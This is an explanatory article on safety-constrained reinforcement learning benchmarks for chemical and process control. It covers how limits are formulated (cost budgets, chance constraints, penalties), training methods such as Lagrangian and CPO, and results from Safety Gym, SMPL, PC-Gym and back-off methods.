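# Safety-constrained benchmarks for reinforcement learning in chemical, energy and supply-chain control

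## How plants are controlled and how a learning controller is given limits

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and shifts towards the actions that score well. Engineers have spent about a decade exploring RL for controlling chemical plants, power grids and supply chains. They work mostly in simulators because a controller makes mistakes while learning, and these could be dangerous in a real plant. A safety-constrained benchmark is a collection of such simulators with limits, such as a maximum temperature, a storage capacity or a rated load for a power line. Each simulator returns a score for good operation and a separate count of broken limits, and researchers compare training methods on both.

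The same controller can pass or fail depending on how the benchmark's designers state the limit, so their wording partly determines how far a good result carries over to a plant.

### A cooled reactor and its usual controllers

A plant can be, for example, a stirred tank in which a chemical reaction gives off heat. Reactants flow in, product flows out, and cold water runs through a jacket around the tank. Sensors provide measurements of the temperature and concentration inside. An actuator is a device the controller can move, such as the valve that sets the flow of cooling water. The setpoint is the temperature at which the operators want the reaction to run, say 350 kelvin. Disturbances are outside changes that affect the temperature, such as warmer cooling water on a summer afternoon or a more concentrated feed. In this example, the temperature also has a limit of 360 kelvin, because the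 product spoils above it and, at somewhat higher temperatures, the reaction produces heat faster than the jacket can remove it.

Most reactors like this one run on a PID controller, short for proportional, integral and derivative. It looks at the error $e(t)$, here the measured temperature minus the setpoint, and computes the valve opening as

$$u(t) = K_P\,e(t) + K_I\int_0^t e(s)\,ds + K_D\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}.$$

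The proportional term opens the valve wider the hotter the tank is. The integral term adds up past error, so a small persistent offset, like the one on the warm-water afternoon, eventually produces enough extra cooling to remove it. The derivative term responds to how fast the temperature is changing. An engineer tunes three numbers, one for each term. PID dominates this bottom layer of plant automation, according to *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025), but tuning is hard when a process is complex or changes over time. The formula also doesn't include the limit of 360, so engineers keep a PID loop away from it by leaving a margin below it and installing separate alarms and shutdowns.

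Model predictive control (MPC) handles the limit directly. At each control interval, a solver uses a mathematical model of the reactor to search for the best sequence of valve positions over, for example, the next twenty minutes that keeps the predicted temperature below 360 throughout. The controller carries out only the first move, then measures again and solves the problem again. Bloor and colleagues count this explicit treatment of constraints as a major advantage of MPC over RL. MPC needs a model accurate enough to rely on and a calculation that finishes in time. Strongly nonlinear behaviour, uncertainty and on-off decisions (such as which of three pumps to run) all make that calculation harder.

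RL moves most of the computation to the training stage, so the trained controller can turn a measurement into a valve position almost instantly. Training requires only samples of how the process responds, not closed-form equations. RL also suits problems in which a decision matters much later, such as choosing setpoints when electricity prices change about as fast as the reactor does. However, standard RL lacks guarantees that operators are used to, such as a stable closed loop and setpoint tracking without a lasting offset. Many of the projects that Bloor and colleagues survey keep the older controllers and use RL to tune a PID loop or pick the schedule that an MPC then carries out.

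### Policy, reward and cost

RL divides time into steps. At each step, the trained rule, or policy, takes the reactor's state as input and outputs an action. The reactor then moves to a new state, partly by chance. In an example from Bloor and colleagues, high coolant flow lowers the temperature with 90% probability and, because of a disturbance, leaves it unchanged with 10% probability. The simulator then returns a reward, which might be higher when the temperature is closer to 350 and the pumps use less energy. One run from a starting state to a fixed end is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is the return. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, which is the average return over all the chance events.

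A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a second number, the cost, which the simulator reports separately from the reward. For the reactor the simplest choice is a cost $c_t$ of 1 at every step above 360 kelvin and 0 otherwise. With $r_t$ for the reward, $H$ for the last step and $\pi$ for the policy, the problem becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H} c_t\Big] \le d .$$

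The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost per episode is at most $d$, the cost budget. A problem can have several costs, each with its own budget, and many papers discount later steps so that they weigh less than early ones.

The mathematics of CMDPs is older than deep learning, and the usual reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book. CMDPs became the common way to formulate safe RL problems largely through work at the AI company OpenAI. In *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) proposed them as the standard and released Safety Gym, a benchmark built around them.

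### Five ways to state one limit

The most obvious way to keep the reactor below 360 kelvin is to subtract a penalty of $w$ points from the reward for every step above the limit and train as usual. Ray and colleagues object that nobody can work out the right $w$ from a safety requirement before training. Too small a penalty leaves the policy unsafe, and too large a one can stop it learning anything. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) found evidence for this objection in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They trained policies on each of eight robot tasks with 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10, and the weight that brought violations to the allowed level varied with both the task and the level. Ray and colleagues also object that a fixed penalty does nothing to keep the policy within limits during training, which matters much less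 in a simulator than on the physical plant.

The CMDP formula replaces the weight with a budget for expected cumulative cost, which is easier to discuss with a plant manager. A budget fits quantities that add up over time. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car whose total energy use must stay below what its battery holds. In a reactor, hot steps add up to wear on the catalyst, but the danger of a runaway reaction doesn't accumulate in this way. Bloor and colleagues call the result of using such a budget "statistical safety", meaning that individual episodes may break the limit as long as the average stays low. They judge this insufficient for most engineering systems, which typically need limits to hold at every step, in training as well as in use.

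Control engineers usually require a limit to hold at every step, for example that temperature is at most 360 for all $t$. The robotics benchmark *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) states constraints in this way and lets researchers inject disturbances into the actions, measurements and dynamics to test whether the constraints hold. If a large enough disturbance can always occur, no policy can meet such a requirement with certainty. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) also describes a softer constraint, which requires only the expected cost at each step to stay below a threshold. The two are easy to confuse when written down, but only the strict one rules out a bad episode.

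Chance constraints admit the randomness openly. Write $x_t$ for the temperature at step $t$. An individual chance constraint applies to each step separately:

$$P(x_t \le 360) \ge 1-\delta \quad \text{for each } t.$$

A joint chance constraint applies to the whole episode at once:

$$P(x_t \le 360 \text{ for all } t) \ge 1-\delta.$$

The probability of a violation at a single step can be much lower than the probability of at least one violation in an episode. If each of 100 steps has a 1% chance of exceeding the limit and the steps are independent, 63% of episodes will contain a violation. If the steps are not independent, the share can be anywhere from 1% to 100%, depending on how the violations are spread across episodes. In a real reactor, one hot step tends to follow another, so violations cluster in fewer episodes and the share is below 63%. A constraint called "joint" does not always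 limit the probability for the whole episode. Bloor and colleagues use the term for their general control problem but write it with a separate probability for each step.

The example below compares three policies over 100 episodes of 1,000 steps each. It assumes that the observed shares are the true probabilities and that the hot steps are spread evenly across each episode.

| Behaviour over 100 episodes | Mean cost (budget 25) | Below 360 at any given step (at least 97%) | Below 360 for the whole episode (at least 97%) | Episodes costing more than 25 (at most 3%) |
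|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare long excursions: 95 episodes cost 0, 5 cost 400 | 20, pass | 98%, pass | 95%, fail | 5%, fail |
| Constant brief excursions: all 100 cost 20 | 20, pass | 98%, pass | 0%, fail | 0%, pass |
| Rare total failures: 97 cost 0, 3 cost 1,000 | 30, fail | 97%, pass | 97%, pass | 3%, pass |

All three fail a strict limit that applies at every step. The last column shows another variant listed in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, which caps the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds a threshold.

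The policy with rare long excursions stays well within the CMDP's budget, even though one episode in twenty spends 400 steps above the limit. Its mean cost equals that of the policy that overshoots briefly in every episode. A penalty in the reward cannot separate the two either, since both lose $20w$ points on average. An operator would hardly regard them as equal. If the brief overshoots are a degree or so, the policy that makes them may be a nuisance and the other a hazard, but the 0-or-1 cost does not measure how hot the tank became. If all five long excursions happened during start-up, the share of safe episodes at those steps would be 95%, and the policy with long excursions would also fail the individual chance constraint.

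Some of these forms bound each other. The probability of any violation is at most the expected number of violations. Wachi and colleagues give this inequality, which control theorists have used to turn a joint chance constraint into a cumulative one. With a cost of 1 per hot step, a budget of 0.05 therefore guarantees that at most 5% of episodes contain a violation. A budget of 25 gives no such guarantee, because the bound is greater than 1, but it does limit the share of very bad episodes. By Markov's inequality, at most 25/400, or 6.25%, of episodes can have a cost of 400 or more, and the rare-excursion policy is just under that limit.

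The joint chance constraint is closest to what a plant needs, but benchmarks rarely use it. Wachi and colleagues call it quite challenging to solve directly, and found that most earlier work relied on approximations or on strong assumptions about the system. More recently, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) developed a training method that accepts whole-episode probabilities as constraints. They prove that, with high probability, the violation throughout training stays below a level that depends on the bias of the estimates and on how many simulated runs go into each update. They used the method to train controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone, but note that the practical version does not meet every assumption of the proof.

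### How training methods hold a policy to its budget

One option is to train the policy without constraints and add a filter that changes dangerous actions before they reach the actuators. The families below instead build the budget into training.

Lagrangian methods subtract the cost from the objective with a weight $\lambda$ that the algorithm adjusts as it goes. Writing $J_R$ for the expected return and $J_C$ for the expected cost, they maximise $J_R - \lambda(J_C - d)$ over the policy, and between policy updates they apply

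$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\big),$$

where $\eta$ sets the speed. The code example in SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, documentation for a library of safe-RL algorithms, has a budget of 25, a starting weight of 0.001, a speed of 0.035 and a policy whose episodes cost 50. Under the plain rule above, one update takes the weight to 0.001 + 0.035 × 25 = 0.876. The next policy update then gives the cost nearly as much say as the reward. The weight keeps climbing while the policy is over budget and falls only once it is under, by which time the policy may have become far too cautious. Then the weight sinks, the policy grows bolder, and the cycle starts again.

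The plain rule for updating $\lambda$ is a control loop with integral action alone. As a remedy, Adam Stooke and colleagues proposed in 2020 to update $\lambda$ with a full PID rule, also taken from control engineering. In tests by Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) in *Safety-Gymnasium*, the PID version was far above the budget for less of its training. But Spoor and colleagues, using only the proportional and integral terms, found no consistent winner. On one navigation task with a budget of 10, this version finished at a cost of 27.5, while the plain rule finished at 9.1.

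According to OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a Lagrangian weight can be added to almost any RL algorithm. The base algorithm determines whether the method uses replay, which means storing past experience and training on it repeatedly. SAC-Lagrangian, DDPG-Lagrangian and TD3-Lagrangian use replay, while PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian gather new episodes for each update and then discard them. Replay can help with safety because, as Ray and colleagues point out, a method without it has to keep running into danger to keep learning about it. But most of the stored experience comes from earlier versions of the policy, so a cost estimate learned from it can lag behind what the current policy does, and the weight $\lambda$ may then be adjusted using an inaccurate estimate. There is less evidence on Lagrangian methods with replay. Spoor and colleagues ran their main study on PPO and report only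 preliminary results for SAC, in which the trade-off between return and cost took a different shape.

Trust-region methods limit how far the policy may move in one update. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, approximates the return and the cost near the current policy, then solves for the step that most improves the return while keeping the approximate cost within budget and the new policy close to the old one. It computes the weight on cost from scratch at each update. If the approximations hold, every intermediate policy should stay nearly within budget, but on Safety Gym they often failed. Averaged over 18 environments, CPO kept 78% of the return of unconstrained PPO, but its excess over the budget was 59% of PPO's. The two Lagrangian methods cut the excess to 2 or 3% of PPO's and kept between a quarter and a third of the return.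 Ray and colleagues note that this contradicts the original CPO paper. Implementation may account for part of such disagreements. In a comparison by Ji and colleagues, three code libraries running CPO on the same task under the same budget ended at 1.25, 1.63 and 2.49 times the budget.

Penalty methods such as P3O (Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization) again use a penalty, but apply it only to the amount by which $J_C$ exceeds its limit $d$. The policy maximises its return minus $\kappa \max(0,\ J_C - d)$, so a policy within the limit incurs no penalty, and for a large enough $\kappa$ the best policy also solves the constrained problem. P3O combines this with PPO's method of keeping updates small, which avoids CPO's heavier calculations. Users still have to choose $\kappa$ by trial and error, and Bloor and colleagues warn that penalty methods in general do not guarantee strict compliance.

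Switching methods such as CRPO (Constraint-Rectified Policy Optimization) use neither a weight nor a penalty. Before each update, the algorithm estimates the current cost. If the estimate is above the budget plus a small tolerance, the update only lowers the cost; otherwise it only raises the return. A noisy estimate near this threshold can make the algorithm choose the wrong update.

*On-Policy Algorithms*, a page of benchmark results from another library, OmniSafe, compares these families under a single budget of 25 but has no figures for CRPO. In the PointGoal1 task, a simple robot must reach a series of goals while avoiding hazardous areas. In AntVelocity, a four-legged robot must run without exceeding a speed limit. The cost columns give the mean and standard deviation over repeated evaluations.

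| Algorithm | PointGoal1 reward | PointGoal1 cost | AntVelocity reward | AntVelocity cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (no constraint) | 25.4 | 55.7 ± 35.6 | 5,978 | 958.1 ± 134.5 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 13.0 | 25.8 ± 35.0 | 3,262 | 12.1 ± 6.6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 18.5 | 23.0 ± 8.5 | 3,042 | 19.5 ± 20.2 |
| CPO | 20.5 | 28.8 ± 7.8 | 3,099 | 14.1 ± 3.4 |
| P3O | 1.6 | 31.1 ± 80.0 | 2,637 | 20.7 ± 10.2 |

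Every constrained method meets the budget on average on the speed task, but only TRPO-Lagrangian does on the navigation task, whose layout changes at random. The spreads matter as much as the means. P3O's mean on PointGoal1 is six points over budget with a standard deviation of 80, a pattern consistent with rare long excursions. Spoor and colleagues also found, across ten training runs per setting, that a method that complies on average can still produce individual runs that exceed the budget. They ask whether practitioners should train against a stricter budget than the one they need. This is a form of constraint tightening, which process engineers also apply to physical limits.

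### Safety Gym and the budget of 25

Before 2019, papers on safe RL tended to use their own environments and ways of counting failures, which made methods hard to compare. Safety Gym offered 18 constrained environments in which a simulated robot reaches goals, presses buttons or pushes a box while avoiding hazards, fragile objects and moving obstacles. The environments report reward and cost separately, and by default the cost is 1 for a step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise. Ray and colleagues asked researchers to report the final policy's return and cost, along with the average cost per step over all of training.

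Two projects from Peking University continued these conventions in 2023. Safety-Gymnasium rebuilt Safety Gym's environments after a software component they relied on lost support. It added new robots, camera-based tasks and multi-robot tasks, and came with SafePO, a library of 16 algorithms. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) gathers dozens of algorithms behind one interface, so a researcher can run most of the families above on a new environment with little extra code.

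Ray and colleagues set the budget to $d = 25$ for every constrained algorithm in their experiments. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps, so this budget allows an unsafe interaction in 2.5% of steps. They give no reason for choosing 25. Safety Gym's environments do not contain a budget, because its designers regarded the threshold as a decision for whoever designs the system. The value nevertheless became customary. Four years later, SafePO's example code, OmniSafe's published results and Safety-Gymnasium's tables all used it. In Safety-Gymnasium's tables, a cost of "1.00" means exactly 25.

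Using the same budget of 25 across tasks hides large differences in difficulty. By OmniSafe's figures, meeting it requires cutting unconstrained PPO's cost by about 55% on PointGoal1 and about 97% on AntVelocity. In the reactor, with one-minute steps, it would allow an average of 25 minutes above 360 kelvin per episode. The same number has a different meaning in benchmarks that measure cost in units other than steps.

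Spoor and colleagues measured how much the choice of budget affects the return. With the plain Lagrangian rule, tightening the budget on PointGoal1 from 25 to 10 cut the return from 22.8 to 6.6. On a hopping-robot task, loosening it from 25 to 400 changed a return of about 1,683 by less than one point. They conclude that testing an algorithm at a single budget is not enough to judge how good it is. For each of their eight tasks, they recommend at least two budgets, one at which the constraint strongly limits the return and one at which it does not. The recommended budgets range from 5 to 400 and do not include 25.

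## Chemical process simulators: Industrial Benchmark, SMPL and PC-Gym

A cost budget works only in a simulator that reports cost separately from reward. Safety Gym's robot tasks did this from the start, but industrial process simulators adopted it later. The Industrial Benchmark (2017) and SMPL (2022) made safety part of the reward. PC-Gym (2024) reports constraint violations alongside the reward and lets the user decide how to handle them.

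### Wear and failed runs as part of the reward

*A Benchmark Environment Motivated by Industrial Control Problems* (Hein, Depeweg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Industrial Benchmark, which draws on work at Siemens with gas and wind turbines. Its designers invented equations that pose the same difficulties as controlling these turbines, such as delayed effects and noise that changes with the operating point, but do not model any real machine. The policy observes 6 variables, while a full description of the system takes 20.

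The policy steers with three variables, velocity $v$, gain $g$ and shift, each between 0 and 100. A further variable $p$ stands for an outside condition, such as the load that customers demand of a power plant. Velocity, gain and $p$ produce an operating cost at each step of

$$\theta_t=\exp\left(\frac{2p_t+4v_t+2.5g_t}{100}\right).$$

The policy observes only a weighted average of this number's values from five to nine steps earlier, plus noise and a term that depends on shift. Hein and colleagues call the result consumption. A move that raises the number at step 20 first affects consumption at step 25, has its largest effect at step 27 and has no effect after step 29. By then the policy has made several other moves, and it has to learn which one raised consumption.

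The second quantity, fatigue, represents wear and trades off against operating cost. With gain and $p$ both at 50, lowering velocity from 50 to 30 cuts the operating cost from about 70 to 32 but raises the base level of fatigue from about 61 to 95. Fatigue also depends on two hidden variables. Once either reaches 1.2, that variable grows by 10% per step up to a ceiling, unless the policy moves the steering variables into a narrow region that resets it. In an example run with random actions, this growth began at about step 90, and fatigue soon dominated the reward.

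The reward is minus consumption, minus three times fatigue. A unit of fatigue therefore lowers the reward as much as three units of consumption, at every level of wear. The benchmark does not define a limit on fatigue, but fatigue is observable, so a researcher could choose one and count the steps above it. The return alone does not show whether a policy had a runaway.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *SMPL*, stayed closer to real plants. They built five simulators from published models of manufacturing processes.

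| Environment | Process | Actions | Measurements | Maximum steps | Reward for a failed run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReactorEnv | Cooled stirred tank | 2 | 3 | 100 | −1,000 |
| AtropineEnv | Atropine, a medicine, made in three reactors and a separator | 4 | 39 | 60 | −100,000 |
| PenSimEnv | Penicillin fermentation | 6 | 9 | 1,150 | −100 |
| mAbEnv | Monoclonal antibodies | 9 | 1,970 | 200 | −100 |
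| BeerFMTEnv | Beer fermentation | 1 | 8 | 200 | −200 |

A run fails if an action or measurement leaves its permitted range, or if the simulator reports an error. The run then ends and the policy receives the reward in the last column. This reward must be no higher than the total from receiving the worst possible reward at every step of a full run. Otherwise, a policy that was receiving negative rewards could improve its return by failing early.

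This rule is stricter than the Industrial Benchmark's because crossing a limit once ends the run. But it treats a temperature one degree over the limit the same as an explosion, and stopping the run makes it impossible to see whether the policy would have recovered. It also does not distinguish dangerous plant conditions from software failures. Zhang and colleagues observed that RL algorithms tended to exploit the simulators, whose equations can break down outside the region where they are reliable. The failure reward therefore partly teaches a policy to avoid conditions that make the simulator fail.

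The published results show that mean reward is a poor measure of safety. On the stirred tank, three algorithms that trained for 2 million steps in the simulator had a mean of exactly −1,000 with no spread, so every run must have failed. PPO's mean was about −32 with a standard deviation of 181. These figures would be similar if about 3% of the rewards came from failures and the rest were close to zero, but Zhang and colleagues do not report how many runs failed. They write that a control algorithm should be "first and foremost safe", yet compare algorithms only by the mean and spread of the reward.

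Offline RL, in which an algorithm learns only from recorded data, was more successful. On the stirred tank, the data came from an MPC that experts had tuned. The best offline method scored −0.10, compared with −0.19 for the MPC. RL clearly improved on the experts' controller only on atropine.

Keeping safety inside the reward also rules out some experiments. The Lagrangian methods and CPO need a cost signal to compare with a budget, so they cannot run on these benchmarks unless someone adds that signal. Researchers also cannot tighten the limit and measure how much return they lose, as Spoor and colleagues did with robots, because a heavier penalty changes the scale of the return. According to *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025), most constraints in process control still end up as penalties in the reward, even though constrained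 RL methods exist.

### PC-Gym's reactor, limits and disturbances

Bloor, Torraca and colleagues (2024), in *PC-Gym*, describe an open-source library, developed mainly at Imperial College London, for building and testing process-control problems. Its main example is a cooled stirred tank in which substance A turns into substance B and gives off heat. Two equations describe it, one for the concentration $C_A$ and one for the temperature $T$. In both, $z=k\,C_A\,e^{-E_A/RT}$ is the rate at which A reacts:

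$$\frac{dC_A}{dt}=\frac{q\,(C_{A_f}-C_A)}{V}-z$$

$$\frac{dT}{dt}=\frac{q\,(T_f-T)}{V}-\frac{\Delta H_R\,z}{\rho C_p}+\frac{UA}{\rho C_p V}\,(T_c-T)$$

The first term in each equation is the effect of the feed, which enters at flow rate $q$ with concentration $C_{A_f}$ and temperature $T_f$ and gradually replaces the contents of the tank, whose volume is $V$. The term with $z$ is the reaction. It consumes A in the first equation and heats the tank in the second, where $\Delta H_R$ is negative because the reaction releases heat. The last term is the cooling, which is stronger the further the cooling water's temperature $T_c$ is below the tank's. A hotter tank reacts faster, which heats it further. Because this effect is exponential while the cooling is linear, the tank can become unstable.

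The policy controls only $T_c$, between 295 and 302 kelvin. An episode covers 25 minutes in 60 steps of 25 seconds. In the standard task, the policy must bring $C_A$ to 0.85, then 0.90, then 0.87, with no limit on the tank's temperature. When the tank is steady, the first equation allows only one temperature for each concentration, so a temperature limit compatible with all three targets mostly restricts how the policy moves the tank from one target to the next.

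A user adds such a limit with two entries. One names the variable and its bounds, for example `{'T': [327, 321]}`, and the other gives the direction of each inequality, `{'T': ['<=', '>=']}`. The episode can continue after a violation, and the simulator returns information about violations with each step. A user can therefore count the steps outside the range, see whether the policy recovers, or turn the violations into the cost of a CMDP.

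The user defines disturbances in a similar way, by picking a quantity such as the feed temperature, giving its range, and supplying a list of its values at every step. The policy receives the disturbance as an additional observation. In the published example, Python draws a random feed temperature once, when it builds the list, so a user who wants a different disturbance in each episode has to rebuild the environment each time.

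For constrained problems, Bloor, Torraca and colleagues write the limits as individual chance constraints, with a separate allowed probability of violation for each limit at each step. They judge the trained policy by a stricter joint measure, the probability that it breaks any limit at any step of an episode. They estimate this probability by running the policy many times and calculating the share of episodes with at least one violation. A policy can therefore meet every individual constraint and still do badly on the joint measure.

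### A reference controller that knows the future

PC-Gym compares each policy with an oracle, a nonlinear MPC that has information no real controller could have. The oracle uses the reactor's exact equations and its true state, without measurement noise. It also receives in advance the random values the simulator will use, including future disturbances. If the feed will turn hot at step 20, the oracle can start cooling before then. Bloor, Torraca and colleagues use a 17-step horizon for the stirred tank in the main experiments, so the oracle could react seven minutes early.

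The oracle and the policies have the same objective. In the main experiments, the reward at each step is the negative squared distance from the target, with each variable rescaled by its range. The library can also penalise abrupt control moves, but these experiments set the penalty's weight to zero. The optimality gap is the oracle's median return minus the policy's, on a normalised scale.

An oracle's score shows roughly how much a policy could improve. If a policy and the oracle both score badly, the task is hard, but if only the policy does, better control was possible. The gap between them does not show whether the policy would beat the MPC in a real plant, because that MPC may also fall short of the oracle by an unknown amount. It works from an approximate model and noisy sensors, and detects a disturbance only once it has begun. Ranking the policy against such an MPC requires a separate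 comparison. Zhu, Castillo and colleagues (2022) compared reinforcement learning with MPC on two simulated batch processes in *Benchmark study of reinforcement learning in controlling and optimizing batch processes*, and found that it gave comparable control with less computation during operation.

The oracle gives only an approximate upper bound on performance because it plans a limited number of steps ahead, just two in the crystallisation task. A controller that plans further ahead could in principle do better.

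### Three algorithms on four processes

Bloor, Torraca and colleagues trained SAC, PPO and DDPG on the stirred tank and three other processes. The extraction column moves a dissolved substance between a liquid and a gas in five stages. In the crystalliser, the policy controls the size of potassium sulphate crystals through the temperature. The four-tank system has two pumps that each feed two tanks, so correcting one water level disturbs another. Each algorithm trained for 50,000 steps (about 830 episodes on the stirred tank) with a software library's default settings and a single random seed. The tasks had no safety limits, and the only randomness was measurement noise. The table shows the optimality gaps, where smaller is better.

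| Process | DDPG | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stirred tank | 0.008 | 0.014 | 0.016 |
| Extraction column | 0.019 | 0.002 | 0.474 |
| Crystalliser | 0.304 | 0.246 | 0.211 |
| Four tanks | 0.950 | 0.579 | 0.743 |

All three algorithms came close to the oracle on the stirred tank, although PPO settled slightly away from two of the three concentration targets. On the extraction column, PPO stayed well off target, while SAC nearly matched the oracle even though it varied the gas flow, which the oracle held constant. All three overshot the target crystal size during the first ten hours. On the four tanks, even SAC, which did best, held one water level at the wrong height. The integral term of a PID controller removes this kind of persistent error, and none of the three algorithms has an equivalent.

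The ranking of the algorithms is less certain than the table suggests, because each algorithm was trained with only one seed. Bloor, Torraca and colleagues report that each policy's return varied little between repeated runs on every process except the four tanks, but those runs all used the same trained policy. SAC beat DDPG on the four tanks, for example, but a second round of training might have reversed the order. The large gaps on the last two processes are probably not due to luck, since all three algorithms had them, but more training might have reduced them. Bloor, Torraca and colleagues considered 50,000 steps ample for problems of this size, while Zhang and colleagues gave their online algorithms 40 times as many.

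### A hotter feed and a temperature limit

Two further experiments on the stirred tank relate more closely to safety. In the first, the policy had to hold the reactor at 340 kelvin while the feed temperature, normally 350, jumped to a new value at step 20 and returned to normal at step 40. During training, the new value ranged from 330 to 370. Over ten disturbances from this range, the mean gap to the oracle was 77 for SAC and 139 for DDPG, on a different scale from the table above. SAC reacted strongly to the hotter feed and DDPG more cautiously, and both stayed noticeably off target throughout the episode.

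Bloor, Torraca and colleagues then raised the feed temperature to 375 kelvin, five degrees above anything in training. SAC's forceful reaction now caused a large spike in the reactor's temperature. Its gap rose to 525 and DDPG's to 408, so SAC, which had done better within the training range, now did worse. A small step outside the training range can therefore change which policy looks better, but the test covered only one disturbance and one trained policy per algorithm, so it doesn't show that SAC is generally more fragile.

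Building a conventional controller into the policy may help with this. *Control-informed reinforcement learning for chemical processes* (2025) reports that, in a simulated stirred tank, a policy with a built-in PID structure was better than ordinary deep RL at following setpoints outside its training range and at handling disturbances it could not observe.

The second experiment added a limit: the temperature had to stay between 321 and 327 kelvin while the concentration target changed. Bloor, Torraca and colleagues trained one DDPG policy on the ordinary reward $r$ and another on

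$$r_{\text{con}}=r-\lambda\sum_i\max(0,\,g_i),$$

with $\lambda=1$. Here $g_i$ is the distance by which the temperature exceeds limit $i$, and it is negative inside the range. The second term grows with the distance outside the limits, so unlike a 0-or-1 cost it treats a large overshoot as worse than a small one. They chose $\lambda=1$ to give the limits and the tracking equal weight. The weights are equal only in name, because the tracking error enters as a square and the violation does not. For small enough deviations the penalty always dominates, which may be one reason why a weight of 1 worked so well.

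The policy with the ordinary reward overshot the temperature range when the target changed, with a reported violation probability of 0.0727. The penalty reduced this to 0.0003, and the oracle had no violations. The penalised policy's gap to the oracle was 0.016, which Bloor, Torraca and colleagues take as a sign that it was more cautious than necessary.

These probabilities do not fit the paper's definition very well. The accompanying plot shows 50 runs of each policy. If the figures come from those runs, a share of episodes would have to be a multiple of 0.02, and neither number is. They do fit a share of time steps. Fifty runs of 60 steps make 3,000 steps, so violations in 218 steps would give 0.0727 and a violation in one step would give 0.0003. If the figures are shares of time steps, the penalised policy broke a limit in 1 of its 50 episodes, or 2%. The other policy did so in at least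 4 episodes and perhaps in all 50, since it tended to overshoot at each change of target. The penalty would still have helped a great deal, but the penalised policy would have broken a limit in 2% of episodes, which is far more than 0.03%.

The experiments also leave out the case that matters most for a plant, which is an unfamiliar disturbance that pushes the temperature towards its limits. The test with the unfamiliar disturbance produced the temperature spike, but its results include no count of broken limits, and the test that did have limits had no disturbance that would push the temperature towards them. PC-Gym's software can combine the two, so anyone could run this experiment.

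The paper demonstrates only one constraint-handling method, penalties in the reward. Bloor, Torraca and colleagues mention Lagrangian methods and CPO as alternatives, but explain that they only wanted to show how flexible the library is. Their work leaves open how CMDP algorithms would perform on these reactors, and under what budget.

### Leaving a margin below the limit

A standard practice in process engineering is to give the controller a stricter limit than the real one, so that the real limit holds nearly always instead of only on average. The difference between the two limits is called the back-off. If the temperature must stay below 360 kelvin and the back-off is 7 kelvin, the controller is given a limit of 353 kelvin. The size of the back-off is hard to choose because too small a value leaves violations and too large a value wastes production.

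Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization*, found a way to set back-offs automatically for Q-learning. In Q-learning a neural network estimates the total future reward that follows from each possible action, and the policy picks the action with the highest estimate. Pan and colleagues train a second kind of network, one for each limit, to estimate how close the plant will come to breaking the limit at the worst moment from now until the end of the run. They compare this to driving at a wall. A driver who looks only at the present distance will brake too late, while one who can foresee the closest approach slows down in time. (They call the estimate an "oracle", but it has nothing to do with the reference controller in PC-Gym.)

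With $Q(x,u)$ for the predicted reward of action $u$ in state $x$, $G_j(x,u)$ for the predicted worst value of limit $j$, and $b_j$ for the back-off, the policy solves

$$\max_u\ Q(x,u)\quad\text{subject to}\quad G_j(x,u)+b_j\le 0\ \text{ for each } j.$$

After training, they simulate 1,000 runs and measure the share that stays within the limits. A root-finding algorithm then raises the back-offs if the share is below the target and lowers them if it is above. This repeats until the share matches the target, which gives the smallest back-offs that meet it. Because the target applies to whole runs, this is a joint chance constraint, which benchmarks rarely use.

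Pan and colleagues tested the method on two simulated batch processes. In the first, cyanobacteria produce a blue pigment over ten days. Nitrate must stay below 800 milligrams per litre, and the ratio of pigment to biomass also has an upper limit. The second is a reactor whose temperature must stay below 420 kelvin and whose contents must not exceed 800 litres. The starting concentrations of the first process and several reaction parameters of both vary randomly between runs. The target violation rate was 1% of runs for the first process and 10% for the second, because the second's limits were harder to meet. They compared the method with a nonlinear MPC that used the nominal, or average, parameter values.

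| Controller | Pigment: runs with a violation | Pigment: product | Reactor: runs with a violation | Reactor: product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning without back-offs | 82% | 0.169 | 44% | 680 |
| Q-learning with back-offs | 1% | 0.166 | 9% | 532 |
| MPC with nominal parameters | 53% | 0.168 | 66% | 714 |

For the pigment, violations fell from 82% to 1% of runs, with less than 2% of the product lost. In the reactor, the back-offs reduced the product by 22% and still left a violation in one run out of eleven. The loss in the reactor could not have been predicted from the pigment result.

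The MPC broke the nitrate limit in 12% of the pigment runs and the ratio limit in 53%, although its optimisation worked correctly. The most productive plan often runs right along a limit, because staying further away would reduce output, and an MPC with nominal parameters plans as though the plant were exactly average. Real runs then scatter around the plan. Suppose the temperature limit is 360 and the plan peaks exactly there, while actual peaks follow a bell curve around the planned one with a standard deviation of 3 degrees. Half of all runs then exceed the limit. If the plan peaks at 357 instead, 16% do. To get down to 1%, the plan has to peak at 353, which is the back-off of 7 from the example above. Measuring again at every interval helps the MPC correct past errors, but each new plan uses the same average parameters and again runs up to the limit. A run that follows a limit for many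 steps also has many chances to cross it, so the share of runs that break it can rise above half, as it did in the reactor.

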